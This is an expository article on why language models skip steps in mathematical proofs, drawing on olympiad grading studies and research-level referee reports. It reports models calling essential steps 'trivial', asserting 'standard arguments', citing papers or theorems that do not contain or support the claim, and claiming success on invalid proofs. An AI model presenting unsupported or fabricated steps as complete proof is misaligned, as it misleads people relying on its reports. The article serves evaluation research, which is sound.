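# Why language models skip steps in mathematical proofs

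## What a complete proof requires and what counts as a shortcut

A mathematical proof is an argument that establishes a statement by deriving it, step by step, from assumptions and results that its readers already accept. Large language models now write proofs for problems ranging from school exercises to open research questions. When asked for a rigorous proof, they often leave out steps on which the argument depends. Referees of research-level proofs have documented models calling such steps standard, assuming them, or replacing them with something easier. Leaving out a necessary step is different from being brief, since some of the best human proofs take five lines and many model proofs are long but still lack the one hard step.

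A lemma is an intermediate statement that the writer proves separately and then uses in the main proof. A proof's strategy is its overall plan, such as induction, contradiction or a particular construction. A gap is an assertion that neither the text nor a correctly cited result justifies. A step is load-bearing if its failure would make the whole proof fail, so a gap there is far more serious than one in a side remark. A shortcut reaches the conclusion without the reasoning the task requires, so a short but complete proof does not count as one.

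### How much a proof may leave out

The strictest standard for a complete proof is David Hilbert's, which is about a century old. As Nesterov (2026) describes it in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies the new statement." Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article that keeps strictly to this system.

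The proofs mathematicians publish are much looser. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, an essay that followed the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, De Toffoli and Duede describe ordinary proofs as "often incomplete, saturated with tacit assumptions and gaps". They add that such proofs rely on the community's background understanding and fairly often contain small mistakes. Many of the gaps are deliberate. In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and observed that refereeing limits the number of certain intentional gaps but does not eliminate them.

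A usable standard has to allow some omissions and forbid others, but it is hard to say which. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, considers three definitions of a gap. If a gap is any inference for which the writer has given no explicit formal derivation, then almost every published proof is full of gaps, including proofs that mathematicians regard as having none. If a gap is an inference for which no formal derivation could exist, then a "proof" that jumps from the axioms to the prime number theorem in a single step has no gap, since a formal derivation of that theorem exists. The third definition, that a gap is an inference nobody could *routinely* formalize, comes closest to what defenders of the formal standard mean. But it leaves "routinely" unclear, and in practice formalizing an ordinary proof is almost never routine. The prime number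 theorem example matters most for judging machine-written proofs, because it shows that an argument can reach a true conclusion without proving it.

Hamami also discusses the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps by what the mathematician did wrong. In an inferential gap, the sequence of statements the mathematician has in mind is not a proof. In an enthymematic gap, the mathematician has a proof in mind but does not write all of it down. In an untraversed gap, the mathematician has not tried to verify directly that each statement follows from the earlier ones. The three can look identical on paper, because a writer can use the word "clearly" to cover any of them. A grader who has only the finished text must therefore ask whether the missing step is true and whether the intended reader could supply it.

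Sometimes the writer of a proof cannot supply the missing details. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022) recounts how the geometer Enriques failed to convince Conforto of a result because he did not supply the details. It also warns that too much detail can make an argument less reliable.

What counts as a shortcut depends on the task as much as on the reader. *ReasFlow* (2026), which presents a multi-agent AI system for applied mathematics, includes the instructions for a model that reviews proofs and scores them out of 100. Under these instructions, the reviewer deducts nothing for skipping standard algebra or a standard inequality, but deducts 5 to 10 points for a non-trivial jump or an "it is easy to see" with no steps behind it. A proof with even one fabricated step gets none of the 50 points for logical correctness and at most 40 points in total. A journal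 referee or an olympiad grader would set the numbers differently, but would also have to distinguish routine skips from suspicious ones.

### Proof assistants, tactics and hammers

Software can enforce something close to Hilbert's standard. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is a program that checks every inference of a proof written in its language. Users rarely spell out each inference and instead issue tactics, which are commands that carry out one or many inferences. According to Lean's language reference, a tactic closes an open goal, replaces it with subgoals, or fails, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The tactic builds a full formal proof, which the kernel, Lean's checking core, then verifies. Lean therefore won't accept an invalid proof because of a faulty tactic, though the tactic may produce a confusing error message.

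A hammer is a tool that tries to prove a goal by passing it to automatic provers. The best known is Isabelle's Sledgehammer. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that Sledgehammer first retrieves known facts that may be relevant to the goal, then translates the goal and those facts into a form that external provers can read. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer tries to rebuild the result as a step that Isabelle can check. *HybridProver* (2025) notes that Sledgehammer is good at short proofs but does not handle induction well.

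A hammer is more useful when the user gives it a proof sketch, which sets out the strategy and the main intermediate claims but leaves out details. *Thor* (2022) gives an example in which a person writes only the chain of claims and calls Sledgehammer to justify each one. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) automates both jobs with a planner that drafts an outline of the whole argument, then works through the gaps until Isabelle accepts the result. In Lean, users mark each gap with the word "sorry". A formal sketch therefore shows exactly where it is incomplete, while a confident sentence in a prose proof can hide a gap.

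Repair means changing a failed proof, usually with the checker's error messages, instead of starting again. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) cites an earlier system whose developers trained a language model to repair whole Isabelle proofs. The experiments on model-written first drafts test the limits of this approach.

### Three things people call short

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short, but it is complete for a reader who knows that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number with a prime factor. That factor cannot be on the list, because dividing the number by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so no finite list contains every prime.

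*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) gives the following as a flawed version of Euclid's proof. Assume that N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M. Therefore M is prime, and it is larger than N, a contradiction. This version sounds much like Euclid's proof and is about as long, so a word count would not distinguish them, but its reason for calling M prime is inadequate. If N = 5, for instance, M is 121, which no number from 2 to 5 divides but which equals 11·11. The sound argument uses a prime factor of M, which need not be M itself.

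The third case is a formal proof in which a single tactic carries out many steps that the reader doesn't see. DeDeo and Duede point out that Lean lets users apply an "overpowered" tactic that closes a goal in a way people find mysterious. Macbeth (2025) shows in a set of slides how much this can shorten a proof. Macbeth's solution to a trigonometry problem from the 1991 AIME, an American school competition, takes three sentences: observe that certain quantities are not zero, clear the denominators, and run a Gröbner basis calculation. That calculation is a mechanical procedure that can determine whether one polynomial equation follows algebraically from others. The three sentences leave out almost all of the algebra, but the software can carry out all the reasoning they omit.

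Formal proofs can also be much longer than their informal counterparts. DeDeo and Duede compare informal and formal versions of a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The informal text has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled statements, such as theorems and lemmas. The Lean version has at least 910 declarations, the units of code that state a theorem, lemma or definition. The number of lines in a formal proof therefore depends heavily on how much its tactics and libraries hide, so it is a poor guide to how much reasoning the theorem needs.

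### A missing lemma and a wrong strategy

Every odd number has the form 4k+1 (5, 9, 13) or 4k+3 (3, 7, 11). The claim is that infinitely many primes have the form 4k+3.

Let P be the product of any finite list of such primes, and let N = 4P − 1. Since N = 4(P − 1) + 3, it has the form 4k+3. No prime on the list divides N, because a prime that divided both N and 4P would also divide their difference, which is 1. N is odd and greater than 1, so it has prime factors, and all of them are odd. The next step is to show that at least one of them has the form 4k+3.

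The load-bearing lemma supplies it: a product of numbers of the form 4k+1 has that form too. For two numbers,

(4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1,

and repeating the step covers any number of factors. If every prime factor of N had the form 4k+1, then N would have it as well, and it does not. So some prime factor has the form 4k+3, and that prime is not on the list. Any finite list can therefore grow, which proves the claim.

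With the list 3, 7, 11 the construction gives

4·3·7·11 − 1 = 923 = 13·71.

Here 13 is 4·3 + 1, the wrong form, while 71 is 4·17 + 3, a new prime of the right form. The lemma guarantees that there is always a factor like 71. But starting from 3 and 7, the construction gives two primes in a row, 83 and then, with 83 on the list, 6971. *Primes of the Form ax+b* continues the sequence to 48601811 = 61·796751, where 61 has the wrong form. Someone who stopped after two rounds might conclude from these checks that N is always prime and that the proof needs no lemma.

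Human authors give this step very different amounts of space, each acceptable for its purpose. Dartmouth's *Math 25 Class 7 Notes, Oct 5 2011* (2011) print the identity in full for students. Conrad, in *Square Patterns and Infinitely Many Primes*, puts it in a parenthesis, and Murty (2017), in *How I discovered Euclidean proofs*, puts it in a subordinate clause. The Lean community's textbook chapter *Elementary Number Theory* states a version of it as a separate theorem, which a tactic proves by checking the possible remainders on division by 4. The same chapter presents the final theorem as a sketch with six gaps for the student to fill. Constructive arithmetic's *Infinitely many primes three modulo four* is much more detailed and, with every definition expanded, needs 467 lines of tactics and 46 earlier results.

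A writer might go straight from "N has the form 4k+3" to "so N has a prime factor of that form" without giving a reason. A number theorist would fill the gap without noticing, but a student who left it in a beginners' exam might lose most of the marks, since the lemma is the one idea the proof adds to Euclid's. Adding the identity repairs the proof in both cases, with no other changes.

A writer could also avoid the whole argument by citing Dirichlet's theorem of 1837, which says that any progression a, a + m, a + 2m, ... contains infinitely many primes when a and m have no common factor. The citation is correct, so the resulting one-line proof has no gap, but it is a shortcut if the task was to prove the result by elementary means.

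A different kind of failure appears when the writer copies the strategy to primes of the form 4k+1. Let P be the product of the known ones and set N = 4P + 1. N has the form 4k+1 and no prime on the list divides it, just as before. But the list containing only 5 gives

4·5 + 1 = 21 = 3·7,

and both factors have the form 4k+3. Coombes, in *Does Euclid's Proof Give Infinitely Many Primes of the Form 4k+1?*, uses this example to show where the method breaks down. The copied proof would need a matching lemma, that a product of numbers of the form 4k+3 keeps that form, and the lemma is false. As *Multiplying With Remainders* works out,

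(4a + 3)(4b + 3) = 4(4ab + 3a + 3b + 2) + 1.

Two factors of the wrong form can multiply to a number of the right form, so the missing statement is false and adding detail cannot repair the argument. The theorem is true, so checking only the conclusion would not reveal the error.

The proof needs a new construction, and both Conrad and Murty use N = (2P)² + 1. Let p be any prime factor of N. It is odd and not on the list, and (2P)² leaves the same remainder as −1 on division by p. Raising both to the power (p − 1)/2 gives (2P)^(p − 1) and (−1)^((p − 1)/2), which must also leave the same remainder. The first leaves remainder 1 by Fermat's little theorem, so the exponent (p − 1)/2 must be even, and p has the form 4k+1. Every prime factor of N therefore has the right form, whereas the earlier proof guaranteed only one. For the list containing only 5, N is 101, a prime equal to 4·25 + 1.

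The experiments on repairing model proofs concern these two defects: a lemma missing from a sound strategy, and a strategy that cannot work. In the second case, choosing a different formula may not help. Murty proved that arguments of Euclid's type, in a precise sense, exist for primes that leave remainder a on division by k only when a² leaves remainder 1. For primes that leave remainder 2 on division by 5, a² leaves remainder 4, so no polynomial can replace 4P + 1 or (2P)² + 1 in such an argument. Dirichlet's theorem still guarantees infinitely many such primes, but a writer cannot prove this by following Euclid's plan.

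## Expert grading of competition proofs

Mathematics competitions are convenient for studying missing steps because olympiad problems require full proofs and olympiad graders have long experience deciding how much a contestant may leave out. In 2025, researchers began giving language models newly published olympiad problems and asking former contestants to mark the answers as they would mark a student's.

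### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Models scored very low on an early test of this kind. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students who qualify through easier contests. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42, and each model attempted every problem four times. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to include all steps and warned that skipping important ones would lower the grade, so a request for brevity cannot explain the skipped steps.

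The four graders had each been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each problem independently. The USAMO publishes no official marking schemes, so the graders wrote their own, using solutions they had taken from an online forum and checked.

The scheme for Problem 1 gives an idea of what a missing step costs. The problem fixes positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that, for every sufficiently large odd n, all the digits of n^k in base 2n are greater than d. Counting positions from the right and starting at i = 0, the digit in position i is

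⌊n^k / (2n)^i⌋ mod 2n,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down and "mod 2n" means the remainder on division by 2n. Writing this down earns 1 point. The next move, worth 3 points, changes the order of the rounding and the remainder:

⌊(n^(k−i) mod 2^(i+1)·n) / 2^i⌋.

When i is less than k, the remainder inside the brackets is a multiple of n. It is not zero, because n is odd, so it is at least n and the digit is at least ⌊n/2^i⌋. This bound earns 2 points. The last point is for choosing n large enough, and the graders withheld it if the proof did not also show that n^k has at most k digits. That omission is easy to fix, since n^k is less than (2n)^k. A contestant who wrote that the digits "clearly" grow with n would skip the step the proof depends on and lose at least 5 points.

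In the first round of grading, all six models averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42, or less than 5%. Petrov and colleagues later added five models. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6 points, or 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. Nearly all of their points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. The grading of these later solutions was not fully blind, so the comparison with the first six models is slightly less reliable, though the difference in scores is large.

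For each failed solution, the graders recorded the first step that was wrong or inadequately explained and assigned it to one of four classes:

- **Logic:** a fallacy or an unjustified leap. Claude 3.7, for example, proved a claim for one index in Problem 2 and then used it for all of them.
- **Assumption:** an unproved or false claim on which later steps relied. In the geometry problem, o3-mini silently assumed that a point lay outside a certain circle, which was false.
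- **Creativity:** a fundamentally wrong strategy. Problem 3 describes a game that Alice can always win, and most models set out to prove that Bob wins.
- **Algebra or arithmetic:** a critical miscalculation.

Logic errors were the most common type of error. The graders also noticed that models tended to treat critical steps as trivial without justifying them. They singled out o3-mini, which frequently labelled essential steps "trivial". The graders found its solutions generally clear and well organized, but it had the lowest score of all eleven models, 0.9.

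The study does not measure how often models skipped steps, because it counts both unjustified leaps and outright fallacies as logic errors. Some models also covered gaps by checking small cases and asserting that the pattern continued, or by citing works that the graders could not find, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in all four of its attempts at Problem 6. The models claimed success in almost every attempt, though o3 stated in two attempts at Problem 2 that it could not give a rigorous solution.

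These scores are out of date, because much stronger models have replaced all eleven in the study, and systems have since earned full marks on harder problems. The study is still useful for its description of what a skipped step looks like to an experienced grader.

### A rule for steps marked trivial

Six problems are too few to compare models in detail. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, June 2025) is much larger, with 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. Thirteen judges with the same kind of olympiad background marked the proofs over four weeks and judged 43% of them correct. This figure is a poor measure of the models' general ability, because the organizers chose competitions on which they expected models to succeed about half the time.

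Each proof received a verdict of correct or incorrect instead of a score. The judges were to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points, which left room for a small slip, an easily settled edge case, or a skipped step "that follows without much reasoning or manual work". They were to reject a proof that

- marked a step as trivial when it was not immediately obvious why;
- left out heavy algebra, even if it outlined the method;
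- generalized from a pattern without proving the relevant properties; or
- cited a source or theorem that does not exist or is hard to find.

The prompt told the models to explain every step and not to skip computations. If a model called a step trivial, the judges were to assume that the model could not derive the step. The key lemma about products of numbers of the form 4k+1 would be a borderline case under this rule, since its proof takes only one line of algebra.

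The judges seem to have applied the standard fairly consistently. Two of them marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and clearer instructions would not have prevented them. But the calculation relies on independence. A subtle gap that tends to fool everyone would show up as agreement, so the true error rate could be higher.

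After several hundred proofs, the grading page began showing judges a list of possible problems written by o4-mini. This might have affected how they treated "trivial" steps, because o4-mini had been told to flag every step marked as trivial, even if the step really was trivial. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how closely the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's own after the list was added.

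The judges also described many errors other than skipped steps, such as reversing inequalities without a reason and confusing angles in geometry problems. When Grok 3 Mini had to prove a fact about every acute-angled triangle, it considered the equilateral case, tried some examples with coordinates, attributed the numerical discrepancies to rounding, and concluded by appealing to symmetry. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 IMO shortlist problem in more than 15 solutions, often where it was irrelevant, at points where the model appeared to be stuck. In both cases, the model wrote other text in place of the hard step, so the omission would not make the proof look short.

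The prompt invited models to say when they could not prove something, but they rarely did. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included such an admission, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

### Correct answers with invalid proofs

Many competitions ask only for a final answer, usually a number, and models did well on these long before they could write good proofs. The MathArena project tests models on competitions soon after they take place. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four answer-only competitions, while the best models tested scored slightly under 40% on the proofs of IMO 2025 (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). The gap between these scores overstates the effect of requiring a proof, because the IMO problems are also harder.

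The Open Proof Corpus allows a fairer comparison because it requires proofs for the answer-only problems themselves. It took 112 problems from four answer-only competitions in 2025, and judges graded the reasoning only in solutions with the correct final answer. It then compared each model's accuracy on final answers with its accuracy when a valid proof was also required.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but their proofs differed considerably in quality. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8% but o3's by almost 30%, and just 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. If these percentages are shares of all attempts, o3's final-answer accuracy would be a little under 90%, and about one in three of its correct answers would have an invalid proof, compared with roughly one in eleven for Gemini.

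Even in mid-2025, the gap between correct answers and valid proofs could be small. On each of the four competitions, when the best model's answer was correct, its proof was valid at least 92.6% of the time, and on one competition it was always valid. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and most common in geometry.

Some of o3's rejected proofs may have had a sound method and too little detail, so the grading does not establish that o3 guessed a third of its answers. A model can find a number by spotting a pattern or trying cases and then write an argument that does not support it, but the rules also reject a proof that describes a long calculation correctly and leaves out the algebra. The published percentages do not separate proofs with too little detail from proofs with a false step. They do show that two models with nearly equal answer scores can differ greatly in how often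 a judge would accept their proofs.

### From gold medals to perfect scores

The publicly available models that MathArena tested on the July 2025 IMO earned fewer than 17 of the 42 points. Google DeepMind (2025) entered an advanced version of Gemini, which officially scored 35, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI did not enter, but three former IMO medallists graded its experimental model and also gave it 35, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*.

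Each system earned full credit on five problems and none on the sixth, so graders took no points off the five solutions for missing steps. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the official graders found Google's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". A few months earlier, USAMO graders had complained that models called essential steps trivial.

MathArena later tested models on more proof competitions, including the 2026 USAMO and two university-level contests, Putnam 2025 and Miklós Schweitzer 2025. The official juries of the two university-level contests agreed to mark the models' submissions. MathArena has since retired all of its competition tests. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that scores were too close to the maximum to be informative (saturation) and that models may have seen the problems in training.

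At IMO 2026, held in Shanghai in July, AI systems reached the maximum score for the first time. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42. Huawei's system Celia also had a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did, according to *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote sent its solutions to the IMO organizers for grading.

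Nvidia's official entry did less well but is better documented. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes candidate proofs, checks them with language models, and revises them. It scored 30 points, one above the threshold for gold. The official graders gave it full marks on Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, and 1 point each on Problems 3 and 6.

### Whether graders still report skipped steps

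Nvidia's system received full marks on four proofs and almost none on the other two. Proofs that were basically sound but careless about details would probably have received several scores of 5 or 6. The system therefore lost no points for small omissions on the four problems it solved, and the other two proofs had serious faults.

A score of 1 could reflect a wrong strategy, a false lemma, or a confident assertion in place of the step the proof depends on, and the marks do not distinguish between these. The system's own checking models and a separate panel of models had both rated these two proofs too highly, so the defects were not obvious, at least to other language models. The system continued searching on Problem 6 after the competition deadline and found a better solution, which independent mathematicians gave 4 of 7 points, but its solution to Problem 3 did not improve.

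Moshkov and colleagues also ran the system on 30 practice problems. A jury of three other language models marked the 25 proofs that had passed the system's internal checks and gave 23 of them full marks. One lost a point over a minor formality. The other received zero because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its answer. The jury did not mark either proof down for calling a step trivial, but two cases marked by models are weak evidence about what human graders would report.

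MathArena has moved to tests that do not need an expert to read every proof, so fewer detailed comments from human graders are now available. One test requires proofs in Lean, which rejects a proof that skips an inference. Another has models try to prove a statement from recent research that is known to be false, and records whether they claim success. On this test, some models still use a move much like o3-mini's, adding an assumption or reinterpreting a concept and calling the change "standard". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better on the August 2026 edition, where none of its 168 responses claimed to have proved the false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said that it could not prove it in the other 91. This is a large change from the 114 admissions in the Open Proof Corpus, although the comparison is loose because the tasks differ.

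Human graders' clearest complaints about steps skipped as "trivial" in competition proofs date from the first half of 2025. The official marks since then suggest that the strongest systems rarely lose points for such steps on problems they can solve. Skipped steps may still account for some of the failures on the hardest problems, but scores alone are not enough to tell.

### What a grade can and cannot explain

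Expert grading is good evidence of whether the readers the contest is designed for would accept a proof. If the graders record their reasons, it also shows where the argument fails. It is much weaker evidence of why the model wrote the proof that way.

When a solution wrongly calls a step trivial, the gap could be any of Fallis's three kinds: no valid argument, an argument left unwritten, or a step never checked. In *Proof or Bluff?*, graders marked the solutions without seeing the models' preceding reasoning, so they could not tell these cases apart. The *Open Proof Corpus* assumes that the model cannot derive the step. That is a reasonable rule for marking, especially when the prompt has asked for every step, but the verdicts cannot confirm that the assumption is true.

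A failed proof is a poor measure of what a model can do. In one experiment in the corpus, o4-mini produced a correct proof in 26% of single attempts on a set of hard problems. When it wrote eight proofs per problem and chose among them by comparing them in pairs, the success rate rose to 47%. The model could therefore prove many theorems that a given attempt had failed to prove. But a successful attempt may use a different strategy, so this does not show that the model could have filled the gap in the failed one.

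An examiner at an oral exam would ask the student to justify a doubtful line, but graders in these competitions mark only the submitted text. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in MathArena's current tests, which do not include follow-up questions or feedback. As a result, a model that could have proved the "trivial" step in two lines receives the same mark as one that had no idea how to prove it.

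## Referee reports on research-level proofs

Referees of research papers usually write down which step of a proof fails and whether a specialist could repair it, so their reports give more detail than a mark out of seven. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, has published many such reports on model-written proofs. It tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published, so a model cannot look up the solution. The project ran three batches of ten problems, in February, June and October 2026.

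### From an open trial to blind refereeing

The first batch was an informal trial. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try them. Each question had a human proof of roughly five pages or less, and most were lemmas from larger works. The organizers set no grading scheme and had no control over how much help the AI systems received. In its *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems people had selected the best of a few attempts to present.

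For the second batch, the organizers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that they accepted only problems with a human proof of at most 8 pages, and had a specialist check each human proof. Each AI system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no human help. A solution could run to 12 pages, four more than the limit for human proofs, so the page limit is unlikely to explain missing steps.

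Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, with two or three reviewing each one. Random animal names replaced the systems' names on the solutions. The possible verdicts were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the first two counted as a pass.

Some referees asked where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The organizers told them to call an error or gap minor if they would trust a mathematician from the field to fix it without further review. They also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. A verdict below "minor revisions" in this batch therefore indicates a mathematical defect or an incomprehensible text.

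### The June verdicts

The organizers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its output. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its developers reported that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted at least four of Momus's calls. ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of errors from OpenAI's servers, leaving 39 solutions to grade.

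| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

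Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees repeatedly remarked on the AI solutions' tendency to treat routine parts "in meticulous detail while glossing over the most difficult steps". Solutions sometimes asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

By a rough count from the editors' summaries, at least eight of the 22 failed solutions based their decisive claim on a citation or an appeal to standard arguments that did not establish it. These eight include all five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures. Among the other failures, some solutions tried to prove a false statement, one proved a weaker theorem than the one posed, and one began from two false inequalities.

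OpenAI's prompt may have contributed to the pattern. It required "complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement, so the model could cite a result instead of proving it. It also instructed the model not to return until it had a complete proof, which ruled out a partial answer. The five failed solutions that were presented as incomplete all came from the harnesses. But the harnesses differ from a single ChatGPT query in many ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prompt.

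### What lay behind the asserted claims

The problem in discrete probability is the easiest to follow. Several independent coins each land heads with probability p. Each coin has a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the coins that land heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

It takes only a few lines to rule out many values. If p is between 1/2 and 1, use two coins with equal weights. The total reaches p only if both land heads, which has probability p², and p² is less than p. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, use three coins with equal weights. At least two must land heads, which has probability

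3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

This falls short of p, because

p − (3p² − 2p³) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) > 0.

The values 0, 1/2 and 1 work, with 1/2 following by symmetry. The hard part is the range up to 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who posed the problem, proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to an almost 40-year-old conjecture. They suspect that covering the whole range could be about as hard as proving that conjecture.

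ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reduced the whole range to two lemmas and attributed both to the literature. The reduction was straightforward and appeared correct, but the cited sources contained neither lemma. The referees noticed that weakening a strict inequality in the first lemma to a non-strict one would give a form of another open conjecture. The UCLA harness relied on a similar pair of lemmas, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to one of them. In both solutions, the unproved lemmas contained nearly all the difficulty.

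ProofCouncil's solution passed, although it covered much less of the range. It proved the inequality when p is 1/k for a whole number k, and when p is 2/k for k at least 6. The second family appeared to be new. The referees asked for minor revisions, mainly because the solution lacked citations and didn't mention the connection to the old conjecture.

An unproved claim can also be true. The matroid problem is based on a fact about linear subspaces. Taking orthogonal complements turns larger subspaces into smaller ones, and doing so twice returns the original. A matroid is an abstract version of linear independence, and the problem is whether a similar reversing map, given on the matroid's basic building blocks, extends to a much larger family of geometric objects. Before the test, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who wrote the problem, gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of guessing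 that the answer is yes and constructing the extended map, but only a 40–50% chance of verifying that the map always produces objects of the right kind.

None of the four solutions to this problem passed. ProofCouncil claimed that a formula describes a nested family of the required objects and that this was already in the literature. One of its citations covered only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They found some ideas but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution was clear and covered easy material at length, but at the crucial step it had only a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant books and papers.

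A small misquotation can hide a gap as well. In the problem on stochastic partial differential equations, a curve evolves under random noise, and the task is to decide whether the process has at most one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution that the evolution leaves unchanged. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly proved the easy part, that such a measure exists. For uniqueness, it cited a theorem as holding for every starting point, when the theorem holds only for almost every one. The exceptions have probability zero under the known measure, but a second invariant measure could be concentrated on them. The model's proof had labeled this claim the "key point". Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

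On the same problem, ProofCouncil wrote one of the best solutions in the batch. Its solution first proves a lemma that controls the irregular term in the equation, then uses it to derive a closely related statement about all starting points. All three referees rated the solution, which used a different method from the human proof, essentially flawless. The ProofCouncil run cost $313, against $11 for the single ChatGPT query. Since ProofCouncil relied mainly on the same model, the failed solution does not show that the model was incapable of the step.

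ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for the von Neumann algebra problem had the same defect in a milder form. Its strategy was coherent, but it cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it. One referee said that the approach works but that this is "by no means obvious or routine". The referees asked for major revisions, including correct proofs of two lemmas. Like the proof about primes of the form 4k+3 without its key identity, this proof had a sound strategy but lacked lemmas it needed. Here, though, even a specialist could not supply the missing part in one line.

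The most extreme case was the metric geometry problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such statement. The rest of the proof was trivial once the model had assumed this theorem.

### Terse proofs and incomplete ones

A step described as "standard" may be unproved, or it may have a published proof. The matroid solution used the word for a claim that nobody had proved. ProofCouncil's solution to the algebraic combinatorics problem used it for some results from recent papers. The solution listed these papers in its bibliography but did not cite them where it used the results. It was also dense, with every step packed into a single proof. Both referees asked only for minor revisions, because the results existed and the argument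 was correct.

Several other passing solutions were hard to read. Referees described ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of the lattice problem as following the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", but one referee found that a reader could justify every claim by looking back a little. In the topology problem, the same model computed a quantity called homology without saying which of several frameworks it was using. The only hint was a single use of the word "cellular". A referee had to work out the framework before checking the computation, but the solution was essentially flawless.

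These proofs were complete, but so terse that a specialist had to reconstruct explanations or links. A solution can also be verbose but incomplete. On the metric geometry problem, the UCLA harness proved many trivialities but only a weaker theorem than the one posed. Its computability solution was correct but so pedantic that referees struggled to follow it, and it proved statements that no mathematician would have bothered to prove.

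Even solutions that passed were uneven in detail. All four systems solved the topology problem by finding a counterexample, and all four gave more detail about standard facts than the field requires. The referees noted that some less standard arguments, which the same level of detail would require, were missing. The proofs still passed because the referees judged the mathematics correct. Uneven detail is therefore a warning sign, but a reader still has to ask whether a specialist can fill in what is missing.

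Checking these proofs takes a lot of time. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that Abouzaid saw "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding of the second batch. Careful detail in the routine parts does not help much, since a referee has to read through it to find the step that matters.

### Premise smuggling

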